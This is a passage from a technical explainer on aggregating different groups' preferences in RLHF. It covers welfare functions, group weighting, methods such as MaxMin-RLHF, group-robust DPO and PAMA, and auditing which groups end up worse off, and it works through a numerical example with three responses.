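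The welfare function determines how finely a developer can control the outcome with weights. With the Nash product and utilities measured from zero, group 2's utility in the example is 6w, where w is its weight, until w reaches 1/3. A developer who wants group 2 to get 1.5 can therefore set w to 0.25. With a weighted sum and no KL penalty, group 2 gets 0, 2 or 3, and it can get a value in between only if there is a tie.

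Weights matter less as the welfare function becomes more averse to inequality. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proves that, when the exponent in its welfare function is sufficiently negative, maximizing weighted or unweighted welfare gives the same max-min allocation. The same tendency appears with power means in the A/B/C example. Lowering group 2's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of A from 40% to 70% under the Nash product (p = 0), but only from 4% to 9% at p = −10.

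Extra weight also magnifies errors in a group's reward model, and small groups tend to have the least accurate models. Suppose group 2's model overrates C by 1 point. At a weight of 0.2, C's combined score is 0.2 too high, and B still beats it easily. At a weight of 0.5, the error is 0.5, enough for C to tie with B. A small group may also already be well served, so small size alone is a poor reason for extra weight.

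### Weights from the worst case

Max-min doesn't ask for weights, but its solution implies some. When the policy can mix responses freely,

max over policies of (min_g u_g) = min over weights of (max over policies of Σ w_g · u_g),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. On the right-hand side, an imaginary opponent picks the weights, knowing that the developer will respond with the policy that has the highest weighted sum. The opponent tries to make this highest sum as low as possible.

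In the example, the highest sum is the largest of 3(1 − w), 2 and 3w. The opponent can lower it to 2 by choosing any w from 1/3 to 2/3. Strictly between those values, the best policy is always B, as under max-min.

Worst-case weighting is appealing because nobody has to justify a particular set of weights. But the weights depend only on the rewards, not on the groups' sizes. In the earlier case where group 2 hardly cares which response it gets, it gets a weight of 0.95.

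Some training methods, such as Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), approach worst-case weights gradually. Brodkey and colleagues note that this method raises the weight on groups with larger losses. It trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A large loss means that the reward model predicts a group's choices badly, which may have little to do with how well the policy serves the group. With the usual logistic loss, even a perfect model has an average loss of about 0.20 on a group whose members pick their preferred response 95% of the time, and about 0.58 if they do so 73% of the time. A rule that compares raw losses could therefore keep adding weight to a group only because its labels are noisy.

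### Adaptive weighting

Adaptive weighting sets the weights during training, according to how each group has fared so far. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, apply it to federated training, in which each group keeps its preference data private and sends the developer only its rewards. Each round has five steps:

1. The language model answers a batch of questions, and each group g returns a reward r_g between 0 and 1 for every answer.
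2. The developer sets each group's weight from h_g, a running average of its past rewards: α_g = e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ e^((1 − h_k)/0.1), where the sum runs over all groups k.
3. The developer combines the rewards for each answer as log( average over groups of e^(α_g·r_g) ).
4. The developer updates the policy to increase this combined reward, minus the KL penalty.
5. The running average becomes 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the group's average reward in this round.

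Step 2 reacts strongly to small differences. If two groups have running averages of 0.6 and 0.8, the first gets 88% of the weight.

As an exception to step 3, the developer uses a plain average of the rewards in rounds where the groups' rewards are already similar, which means a fairness index of 0.99 or higher. The index is the average of 1/(1 + c²) over all questions, where c is the coefficient of variation for each question (the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean).

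The A/B/C example shows how the weights can lead to a compromise. Dividing all values by 3 puts them between 0 and 1. Here, the weights apply to an ordinary weighted sum, and the policy switches straight to the best response in each round. If the policy has always given A, the running averages start at 1 and 0.

| Round | Group 1's running average | Group 2's running average | Group 2's weight | Best response |
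|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | C |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | C |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.94 | C |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 | B |

From round 4 on, both groups get the same reward, their running averages converge, and the policy keeps giving B. This result doesn't require knowing beforehand that group 2's weight should lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

APPA's actual formula makes this compromise harder to reach, because B wins only when group 2's weight is between about 0.41 and 0.59. The formula's exponents are positive, which favours responses that one group loves, as with Park and colleagues' family at α = 1. With many groups, the exponents are small and the formula is close to a weighted sum.

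A more serious problem is that a low reward doesn't always mean neglect. Suppose the members of one group disagree so much that no answer can score above 0.5 with them, while the other group's rewards reach 0.9. The first group then holds 98% of the weight, even if no policy could serve it any better. One remedy would be to compare each group's reward with the highest reward any policy could give it, the benchmark Brodkey and colleagues use in their guarantees.

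### Tests of adaptive weighting

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared an earlier version of the method with three fixed rules, which combine the groups' rewards for each answer by taking the average, minimum or maximum. The data were 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, with each country as one group.

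The language model, Gemma-2-2B, predicted people's answers, either by giving each option a probability or by ranking the options. Its reward from each country depended on how closely its prediction matched that country's pattern of answers, as estimated by a small network trained on the survey data.

The table shows Borda scores for the ranking task. A ranking earns credit for each option in exactly the right position, with more credit for higher positions. A random ranking of four options would score 0.25 on average. The first number in each cell is the average over countries, and the second is the score of the worst-off country.

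| Measure used as the reward | Adaptive | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Borda score | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.44 |

The adaptive method has the best average in one row of the results table but never the best worst-country score. The paper's discussion gives its worst-country score as 0.61 when the Borda score is the reward, but in the table 0.61 is the average. The worst-country score is 0.45, slightly below the 0.47 under plain averaging.

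Taking the maximum, which scores an answer by the country that likes it most, does at least as well as the adaptive method for the worst-off country in every row. That would be surprising if the countries strongly disagreed, but Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

In the probability task, the adaptive method and plain averaging gave almost identical results for two of the three distance-based rewards, probably because this version of the method switched to a plain average whenever the fairness index reached 0.9. Two groups with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 have an index of exactly 0.9, so one group could get twice the other's reward without triggering the adaptive weights.

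*APPA* raises the threshold to 0.99. It also adds two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and OpinionQA, a set of survey questions answered by US demographic groups. In the probability task, the adaptive method had the highest average and the highest worst-group score in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma on the country data, it averaged 0.861 and scored 0.843 for the worst country, compared with 0.839 and 0.812 under plain averaging. The exception was Qwen on the US groups, where the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and the adaptive method 0.780.

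The ranking results are more mixed. The table gives the average and worst-group Borda scores, including those of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

| Groups and model | Before | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
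| Countries, Qwen | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

On the country data, the adaptive method scores highest on both measures with all three models. The paper's headline improvement of up to 28% for the worst-off group comes from Gemma in the first row (0.461 against 0.359). On the US groups, plain averaging has a higher average than the adaptive method with Gemma, and the minimum rule has a higher worst-group score with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma and Qwen, the worst-off US group scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning than after adaptive training.

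Llama's result on the country data shows why the choice of rule matters. Plain averaging raised the average score from 0.461 to 0.526, but the lowest country score fell from 0.450 to 0.417, so at least one country did worse than before.

The adaptive method can beat the minimum rule on the worst group's score because the minimum rule takes the lowest group reward for each answer separately, while the score is the lowest of the groups' averages. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adaptive weighting beats maximizing the lowest group's average utility, which is what MaxMin-RLHF does.

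Both papers report one figure per configuration without error bars, so differences of 0.01 or less may be noise. The same network supplied both the training rewards and the target answers for the test. The task was to predict opinions rather than to write answers people would like. The results make adaptive weighting look promising when groups' opinions are fairly close, but they are weaker evidence about groups that want incompatible things from a chatbot.

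### Weights from public deliberation

A developer could also ask the public to set the weights. People might accept the result more readily than a company's own choice, but someone must first decide who takes part and how to count their votes. If everyone in the A/B/C example voted for the weight that suited their own group, group 1 would win and set group 2's weight below 1/3.

Most people could not say whether a group deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, but they could compare what different policies do. Shapira and colleagues describe how to build a portfolio that contains an approximately optimal policy for each of many aggregation rules. Decision-makers can then choose between policies without first agreeing on a definition of welfare. In the example, the policies always A, always B and always C cover every possible weight under a weighted sum.

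Researchers also study how to learn aggregation rules from past decisions. This would avoid asking people to give the weights as numbers, but the decisions may reveal little about the weights. For example, if a committee used a weighted sum and chose B, we can infer only that group 2's weight was between 1/3 and 2/3. The learned weights would also carry over any unfairness in the earlier decisions.

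### What AI developers have published

Anthropic ran its main public experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

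An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, and used the highest-scoring statements as principles for training a model. Each group therefore counted equally, whatever its size. The score is a Nash product with equal weights, and the zero point isn't arbitrary here, because a rate of zero means nobody in the group agrees.

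The score still depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. Suppose 95% of the first group and 80% of the second agree with statement X, while 85% and 90% agree with statement Y. Y scores slightly higher, at 0.765 to X's 0.760. If the algorithm had split the first group into two groups with the same opinions, X would score higher, at 0.72 to Y's 0.65.

Huang and colleagues merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain influence through repetition. They mention weighting the principles by their scores during training as an alternative, but they didn't try it. The public's principles applied to only part of the training. The public model learned helpfulness from the same human feedback as a comparison model trained on Anthropic's own principles, so the people who gave that feedback kept their influence. The public model showed less social bias than the comparison model on a standard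 test, and the two didn't measurably differ in how well they reflected some political groups relative to others.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. Participants ranked possible responses to prompts on subjects where people's values differ. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and decided through internal review which of them to adopt. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

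OpenAI researchers later published an explicit scoring rule in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), based on data from the same survey. Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. In the fuller version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters thus has twice the weight of one with a single rater and the same average.

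This rule averages ratings without group weights, so a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. If 16 people rate a criterion at 5 and four people rate it at −10, the average is 2, and a response gains points for meeting a criterion that a fifth of the raters strongly oppose. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

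Neither company publishes a welfare weight for any demographic group in these accounts of its work with the public. Hitzig and colleagues present *CoVal* mainly as a research and diagnostic tool and say there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences. For prompts that divide people, they recommend reporting results by subgroup or under alternative weightings.

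## Training one policy on the combined objective

A welfare function and a set of weights define the best policy, but the developer still has to train a language model to follow it. Ordinary RLHF can do this when the welfare function is a weighted sum. Most other welfare functions require a method that adjusts the groups' weights as their utilities change.

### The weighted sum

With fixed weights, each response gets a single reward, r_w = Σ w_g · r_g. The best policy is then the exact solution from ordinary RLHF,

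π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r_w(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the A/B/C example, the weighted rewards are 2.4, 2.0 and 0.6. The table compares this policy with the one that maximises the lowest group utility minus the same KL penalty.

| Objective | β | Chance of A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0.54, 0.37, 0.09 | 2.36 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum | 0.1 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 2.98 | 0.04 |
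| Max-min | 1 | 0.27, 0.45, 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Max-min | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

With the weighted sum at β = 1, the KL penalty reduces group 2's loss, but the group still ends up below the 1.67 it had before training. That is even slightly less than the 1.11 it got under the pooled model at the same β. Raising β to 5 would bring group 2 back up to 1.50, but group 1 would then get only 1.85, so most of the benefit of training would be gone.

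The weights should add up to one, because the formula depends only on the weighted reward divided by β. Weights of 4 and 1 have the same ratio as 0.8 and 0.2, but they make the KL penalty effectively five times weaker. At β = 1, this would reduce group 2's utility from 1.00 to 0.24.

A developer who has already trained a separate policy for each group can get the weighted-sum policy without further training. Xiong and Singh use a 2024 result by Shi and colleagues that the best policy for any weights is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' own best policies, if they were all trained with the same β. In the example, group 1's own policy gives A, B and C 71%, 26% and 4% of the time, and group 2's gives them 4%, 26% and 71% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the powers 0.8 and 0.2, multiplying them and rescaling gives 54%, 37% and 9%, as in the table. Trying different weights therefore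 takes little compute, but the developer has to run every group's model to write each answer.

### The MaxMin-RLHF loop

After learning the group reward models, Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy by repeating three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and use each group's reward model to estimate that group's utility.
2. Pick the group with the lowest utility.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one step.

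Small steps can produce a compromise even though each step serves only one group. In the example, a step for group 1 makes A much more likely and B a little more likely, because B is worth more to group 1 than the average response. A step for group 2 makes C much more likely and B a little more likely, for the same reason. When the steps alternate, the gains of A and C largely cancel, while the probability of B rises until the KL penalty stops it at 45%.

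This can fail if the steps are too large. Suppose β = 1 and the developer trains the policy all the way to the worst-off group's optimum before checking again which group is worst off. Group 1's best policy gives it 2.64 and group 2 only 0.62, so the next round trains entirely for group 2, which reverses the two figures. The policy keeps switching between the two, and each group averages 1.63 over time, less than the 1.67 it had before training.

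Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the loop on GPT-2, with 80% of the simulated feedback favouring positive film reviews and 20% favouring short ones. A policy trained on a pooled reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote positive, short ones. This was a favourable case, because a review can easily be both. They then tested the loop on the larger Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to judge answers by each group's preferences. GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's more than half the time for every group.

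### The dual problem

The loop searches for the right weights and the right policy at the same time. You can instead find the weights first, because the best policy for any given weights has a known formula.

As with the worst-case weights described earlier, max-min amounts to a game against an adversary who picks the weights. With a KL penalty, the developer tries to maximise

Σ w_g · u_g − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

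and the adversary tries to make this as small as possible. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the result is the same if the adversary moves first.

Once the weights are fixed, the developer's best policy is the exponential formula above. Taking its logarithm shows that r_w(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β · log Z for every response. The developer's best achievable value is the average of this quantity, so it is also β · log Z. The adversary is left with the dual problem:

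minimise over w: β · log E_ref[ e^(Σ w_g · r_g / β) ].

The average is over responses from the reference policy. With many prompts, the developer computes the logarithm for each prompt and averages the results. The function is convex, so a standard optimiser can find its lowest point, and it has only as many variables as there are groups. In the example with β = 1, it takes these values:

| Group 2's weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
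|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual function | 2.25 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 2.25 |

The minimum is at equal weights, and the corresponding policy is the max-min policy in the first table.

This contradicts an appendix to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The appendix states that the MaxMin-RLHF solution puts all the weight on one group, so a developer could compute the dual function for each group separately and train for the group with the lowest value. In the example, the two groups tie at 2.25, the highest value in the table. Training for either one would leave the other with 0.62 instead of 1.73.

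The claim probably comes from treating the policy as fixed. If it were, the adversary would do best by putting all the weight on the worst-off group. But in the dual problem the policy responds to the weights, and a policy trained for one group may make another group the worst off. All the weight belongs on one group only if that group is still no better off than any other under its own best policy. This happens in the earlier case where group 2 values the responses at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Group 2's own best policy at β = 1 gives it only 0.11, while group 1 gets 1.57.

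The error doesn't affect Huang and colleagues' main method, which they designed for the different problem of raising one reward while keeping others above a required level. The developer first samples responses from the reference policy, scores them once and uses the scores to find the weights, then trains the policy once on the resulting weighted reward. Huang and colleagues mention applying the same approach to max-min but leave it to future work.

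The second stage relies on the KL penalty. In the earlier example with two responses, each worth 3 to one group and 0 to the other, the dual solution weights the two groups equally, so both responses get a reward of 1.5. Without a KL penalty, every policy would then be optimal, including one that always gives group 1 its favourite. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the penalty makes the coin toss the only optimum.

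Huang and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7b-reproduced, with one reward for helpfulness and one for safety. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and predicted how much safer the model would become at eight weights. After training, six of the eight predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured improvement, and in the other two cases the model was slightly safer than predicted. The weights found in the first stage can therefore be a good guide to the effects of training, at least with two rewards.

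The sample of responses is a likely weak point. If the reference policy gives a response once in 1,000 times, 128 samples will miss it about 88% of the time. With a small β, the trained policy may still give that response often, and the predicted utilities would then be wrong.

### Group-robust preference optimisation

The methods so far need a reward model for each group. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without one. It rearranges the exponential formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

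r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the unknown term β · log Z cancels. The developer can put the remaining terms into the usual reward-model loss and train the policy directly on that loss.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest DPO loss of any group. They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm with the same initials. Each step works as follows:

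1. Draw a comparison at random, so that larger groups come up more often.
2. Compute the policy's loss on it and divide by the group's share of the data.
3. Multiply the group's weight by an exponential function of this figure, then rescale all the weights to add up to one.
4. Update the policy on the comparison, with a step proportional to the group's new weight divided by its share of the data.

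Dividing by a group's share of the labels makes up for how rarely small groups appear. A group with 1% of the labels comes up about once in 100 steps, so each of its comparisons counts 100 times. This is correct on average, but it makes the weights unstable, since a single careless label can raise a small group's weight a lot.

The prompt also includes the user's group, so the policy can answer each group differently. This removes much of the conflict that a welfare function is meant to settle. Ramesh and colleagues prove that making the reward-learning step robust leads to the same loss as making the policy-training step robust. Their proof relies on the fact that, when the prompt includes group labels, the policy that is best for each group separately also solves the max-min problem. In the A/B/C example, the system would give A to group 1 and C to group 2. The method helps groups whose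 preferences the model has learned badly, but it doesn't provide a way to choose one answer for all groups.

Equal losses also don't mean equal utilities. Suppose the reference policy gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, and the developer trains with group labels, β = 1 and unlimited comparisons. Both groups then have an average loss of 0.38, the lowest possible given the noise in their choices, but group 1's utility is 2.99 and group 2's is 0.60. DPO has learned group 2's preferences perfectly and raised the ratio of C's probability to A's about 20-fold, but C started out so rare that group 2 still gets A 78% of the time. A method that uses only losses would treat the two groups as equally well served.

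The reverse can also happen, since noisy labels alone can give a well-served group a high loss, as noted earlier.

Ramesh and colleagues tested language models using global opinion data. They report better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences in loss between groups than with non-robust training. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may lower average performance, and explore a compromise between the worst-case and ordinary objectives.

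### Projection Optimization

For other welfare functions, such as power means, Xiong and Singh approach their target set of acceptable utilities through a series of weighted sums. They repeat these steps:

1. Average the utilities that the policies from all rounds so far have produced.
2. Find the point in the target set closest to this average.
3. Use the direction from the average to that point as the next weights, so that a group further below its target gets more weight.
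4. Find the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

Suppose the target in the A/B/C example is at least 2 for each group, there is no KL penalty, and the first round's policy always gives A. The utilities are then 3 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. The nearest acceptable point is (3, 2), so all the weight goes to group 2 and the second round's policy always gives C. Each group's average utility is now 1.5, and the nearest acceptable point is (2, 2). The weights become equal, and from the third round on the policy always gives B. After t rounds, with t at least 2, each group's average utility is 2 − 1/t, so it reaches 1.9 after ten rounds. Progress slows because the first two policies remain in the mixture. Xiong and Singh's general guarantee for a single target set is weaker, because the part of the error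 that depends on the number of rounds shrinks as 1/√t.

The practical version trains one policy for each objective and combines the policies by taking their geometric mean, so later rounds need no training. It averages the directions instead of the utilities, which Xiong and Singh found more stable. Their tests ran LLaMA2-7B for seven rounds and estimated the rewards from 100 training samples.

With a power mean of p = 0.5, Projection Optimization came closer to the target than three alternatives in nine of ten settings. Its results against max-min training are mixed, although the paper describes its method as better. Max-min training had the higher minimum reward for harmlessness and humour (1.146 against 1.097), while Projection Optimization had the higher minimum for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135).

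The paper also simulates two groups with different targets and compares Projection Optimization with a variant of max-min training. Projection Optimization came closer to the targets in seven of ten settings, but in five of the ten, the second group's target had no effect. In those five, which tested harmlessness and helpfulness, the second group's target only required both rewards to be at least zero. The first group's target already required that, so the overlap of the two targets was the same as the first group's target. In the other five settings, Projection Optimization did better in three and worse in two.

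### Gradient methods and PAMA

Another approach, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), looks for changes that help every group instead of using weights chosen in advance. Each objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that objective fastest. MGDA finds the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length. A small step in that direction improves every objective, unless the average is zero. In that case, the policy is at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves them all.

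This protects each group from losing during training, apart from estimation error, but the result depends on where training starts. The reference policy from earlier gives A 60% of the time, and the groups start at 2.2 and 1.0. If each step helps both groups and training continues until no further joint gain is possible, the policy will end up giving A between 20% and 50% of the time and B otherwise. Group 2 will get between 1.0 and 1.6. If training started from a policy that always gives A, the policy wouldn't change, because any change would hurt group 1.

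MGDA also takes a lot of computation because it compares the full gradients of all objectives. With ten objectives and 10 billion parameters, this takes about a trillion operations per step. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes a shortcut called PAMA, which replaces the gradients with advantages. These measure how much better a response scores on each objective than the policy was expected to score. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and then picks the weights that make the weighted average of the advantages as small as possible. With ten objectives, this takes about ten operations.

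Since no advantage is negative, the smallest weighted average of the advantages is always the smallest single advantage. When PAMA is applied to one response at a time, it therefore reinforces a response only if that response does better than expected on every objective, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. In the A/B/C example, starting from the reference policy, A and C each do worse than expected for one group, so only B becomes more likely, which is a good compromise.

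But the same rule can miss improvements that come from mixing responses. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of three responses. The first is worth 3 to group A and 0 to group B, the second is worth 0 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. Each group's expected reward is 1.33. No single response gives both groups more than that, so the rule changes nothing, even though choosing between the first two with equal probability would give each group an expected reward of 1.5.

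He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, which they describe as a point where no objective can improve without harming another. That describes Pareto optimality, a stronger condition. They partly acknowledge the difference by calling stationarity a necessary condition for optimality. The proof also concerns the altered objectives, in which negative advantages count as zero, so it doesn't rule out the missed improvement described above.

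In their experiments, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum and a cheaper version of MGDA with three models:

| Model | Objectives |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | Positive film reviews and length |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Humour and length |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | Harmlessness and length |

On GPT-2 XL, the weighted sum made answers longer but hardly funnier, while PAMA made them both longer and funnier. In every test, one objective was longer answers, which a model can usually provide without giving up the other objective. The tests therefore show that PAMA can train on two rewards at once, but they provide little evidence about how it works when groups want opposite things.

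### Cost and errors in the reward models

MaxMin-RLHF has to generate new responses and score them with every group's reward model throughout training. The dual method scores one sample of responses beforehand and then trains with fixed weights. Huang and colleagues report that this took about 15 hours per model on one A6000 graphics processor. An earlier paper reported 20 hours on a faster A100 for a method that keeps adjusting the weights. The dual method plausibly saves time, but these figures come from different experiments. Huang and colleagues also point out that alternating between updating the weights and updating the policy needn't converge even when the underlying problem is convex, as the back-and-forth example above shows.

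These savings don't help if the reward models are wrong. The same reward model error can also have opposite effects under different objectives. Suppose again that group 2's reward model overrates C by 1 point. The table shows the groups' true utilities at β = 1.

| Objective | Reward models | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Correct | 2.36 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum | C overrated for group 2 | 2.32 | 1.04 |
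| Max-min | Correct | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Max-min | C overrated for group 2 | 1.83 | 1.57 |

Under the weighted sum, the error makes C more likely and slightly helps group 2. Under max-min, group 2 appears better off than it is, so its weight falls from 0.50 to 0.39 and its true utility drops below the 1.67 it had before training. The dual method uses less computation but gives the same result because it solves the same problem.

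Huang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the loss from using inaccurate reward models is at most proportional to the models' errors. They measure those errors on responses from the reference policy, so a large error on a response that this policy almost never gives hardly affects the measure. Such an error can still matter a great deal if training makes the response common. Small groups' reward models are especially likely to have errors of this kind.

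| Method | Training needed | Main source of instability | Main exposure to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | One run | Same as ordinary RLHF | Each group's errors, in proportion to its weight |
| MaxMin-RLHF | One run, scoring new responses for all groups | Switching between groups | Groups whose utility is overestimated lose weight |
| Dual method | One run after scoring a sample | Little, once the weights are fixed | Same as MaxMin-RLHF, plus responses missing from the sample |
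| Group-robust DPO | One run on comparisons | Large updates from small groups | Noisy labels attract weight |
| Projection Optimization | One run per objective, then none | Noisy estimates of each round's rewards | Errors shift the direction towards the target |
| PAMA | One run | Same as PPO, with fewer updates | One underrated objective can block a good response |

For a developer who wants max-min and has reliable group reward models, the dual method looks like the best starting point, because the developer can see the weights before any compute-heavy training and then needs only an ordinary RLHF run. However, none of these papers tests it on groups of people. Only Xiong and Singh compare their method with another that protects the worst-off objective. The tests of MaxMin-RLHF, the dual method, Projection Optimization and PAMA used no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

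## Measuring which groups end up worse off

After training, the developer can check whether the new policy has left any group worse off. The answer depends on which policy the new one is compared with. A group can do better than it did before training but worse than it would have under ordinary RLHF.

### Three baselines

The developer can compare a group's utility under a policy with its utility under the reference policy, a policy trained on the pooled reward model, or the best policy for that group alone. The table makes these comparisons for two policies in the A/B/C example at β = 1, with differences calculated before rounding.

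| Policy | Group | Utility | Against the reference policy | Against pooled RLHF | Against the group's own best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | 1 | 2.25 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Pooled RLHF | 2 | 1.11 | −0.55 | 0 | −1.52 |
| Max-min | 1 | 1.73 | +0.06 | −0.52 | −0.91 |
| Max-min | 2 | 1.73 | +0.06 | +0.61 | −0.91 |

Max-min leaves group 1 slightly better off than before training but half a point worse off than under pooled RLHF, so its members could reasonably call the policy a gain or a loss, depending on which baseline they use.

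**The reference policy** is the right baseline for testing whether training did any harm. It is fairly easy to beat, because RLHF usually improves things that everyone wants, such as answers that address the question. A group can therefore gain overall while losing on every question that divides people. This baseline also accepts the model's earlier behaviour as the starting point, as the Nash bargaining solution does. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this by measuring a person's welfare as the utility that a model adds compared with choosing between two responses by coin toss.

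**Pooled RLHF** is the right baseline for a developer deciding whether to replace it. A group that ends up worse off than under pooled RLHF may only have lost an advantage that pooling gave it, as group 1 does under max-min.

Comparison with **the group's own best policy** shows how much the group gives up by sharing a policy with others. Groups that disagree can't all have their own best policy, so a shortfall alone doesn't show unfair treatment. Comparing the sizes of the groups' shortfalls is more informative. Under pooled RLHF, group 2's shortfall is about four times group 1's.

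Chakraborty and colleagues use this last baseline to define what they call the alignment gap. Their "impossibility" theorem gives a lower bound on the gap, and the bound is higher for smaller or more distinctive groups. Because the gap is measured from a group's own best policy, a group with a large gap may still have gained from training. Their definition also subtracts the KL penalty from the group's reward under each policy. This reduces group 2's gap under pooled RLHF from 1.52 to 1.26, because group 2's own best policy is further from the reference policy than the pooled policy is. People who use the model don't experience the KL penalty, so an audit should leave it out.

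A developer can also express the shortfall as a ratio. Brodkey and colleagues calculate each group's distortion, which is the utility the group would get from its best fixed policy divided by the utility it actually gets. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per respondent and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method, which can serve different groups differently. A ratio of 1.28 means that the group's best fixed policy would have given it 28% more utility.

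A ratio only makes sense if the utilities have a meaningful zero. Group 2's ratio under pooled RLHF is 2.37, but adding 5 to all of its utilities would lower the ratio to 1.25 without changing anyone's preferences. Differences in utility would stay the same.

### An audit procedure

A developer could audit a trained policy as follows:

1. Choose the groups, the baselines and the prompts before seeing any results. Include prompts on which the groups are likely to disagree.
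2. Recruit members of each group who gave no training labels. Show each of them answers to the same prompt from the trained policy and from a baseline, in random order and without naming the source, and ask for a rating of each.
3. Take the difference between the two ratings, average it for each member, and then average over the members of each group.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for each group's average change.
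5. Report how much the change varies within each group, including how many members lost and by how much.

The judges should be people because training raises the reward model's scores whether or not those scores are right. In the earlier example where group 2's reward model scores C too high, max-min training lowers the group's true utility to 1.57. Measured with the faulty reward model, the group's utility would be 1.83, the same as group 1's, so an audit based on that model would show the two groups as equally well off.

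Another language model can stand in for human judges, but it makes mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues checked a model judge against 120 comparisons they labelled by hand. It agreed with them 85.8% of the time on secular versus traditional values and 78.3% of the time on self-expression versus survival values. Random mistakes make differences look smaller. At 78.3% accuracy, a true win rate of 60% would look like 56%. If the judge makes more mistakes for one group than for another, the mistakes could also reverse the result.

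A cheaper design would use a model judge to rate most answers and people to rate a random sample. The developer could then correct the judge's average score by the average difference between its scores and the human ratings. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) combines sampled PRISM ratings with a model judge's scores to estimate results for separate subject areas. An audit by group would need a separate correction for each group, since the judge may overrate answers for some groups and underrate them for others.

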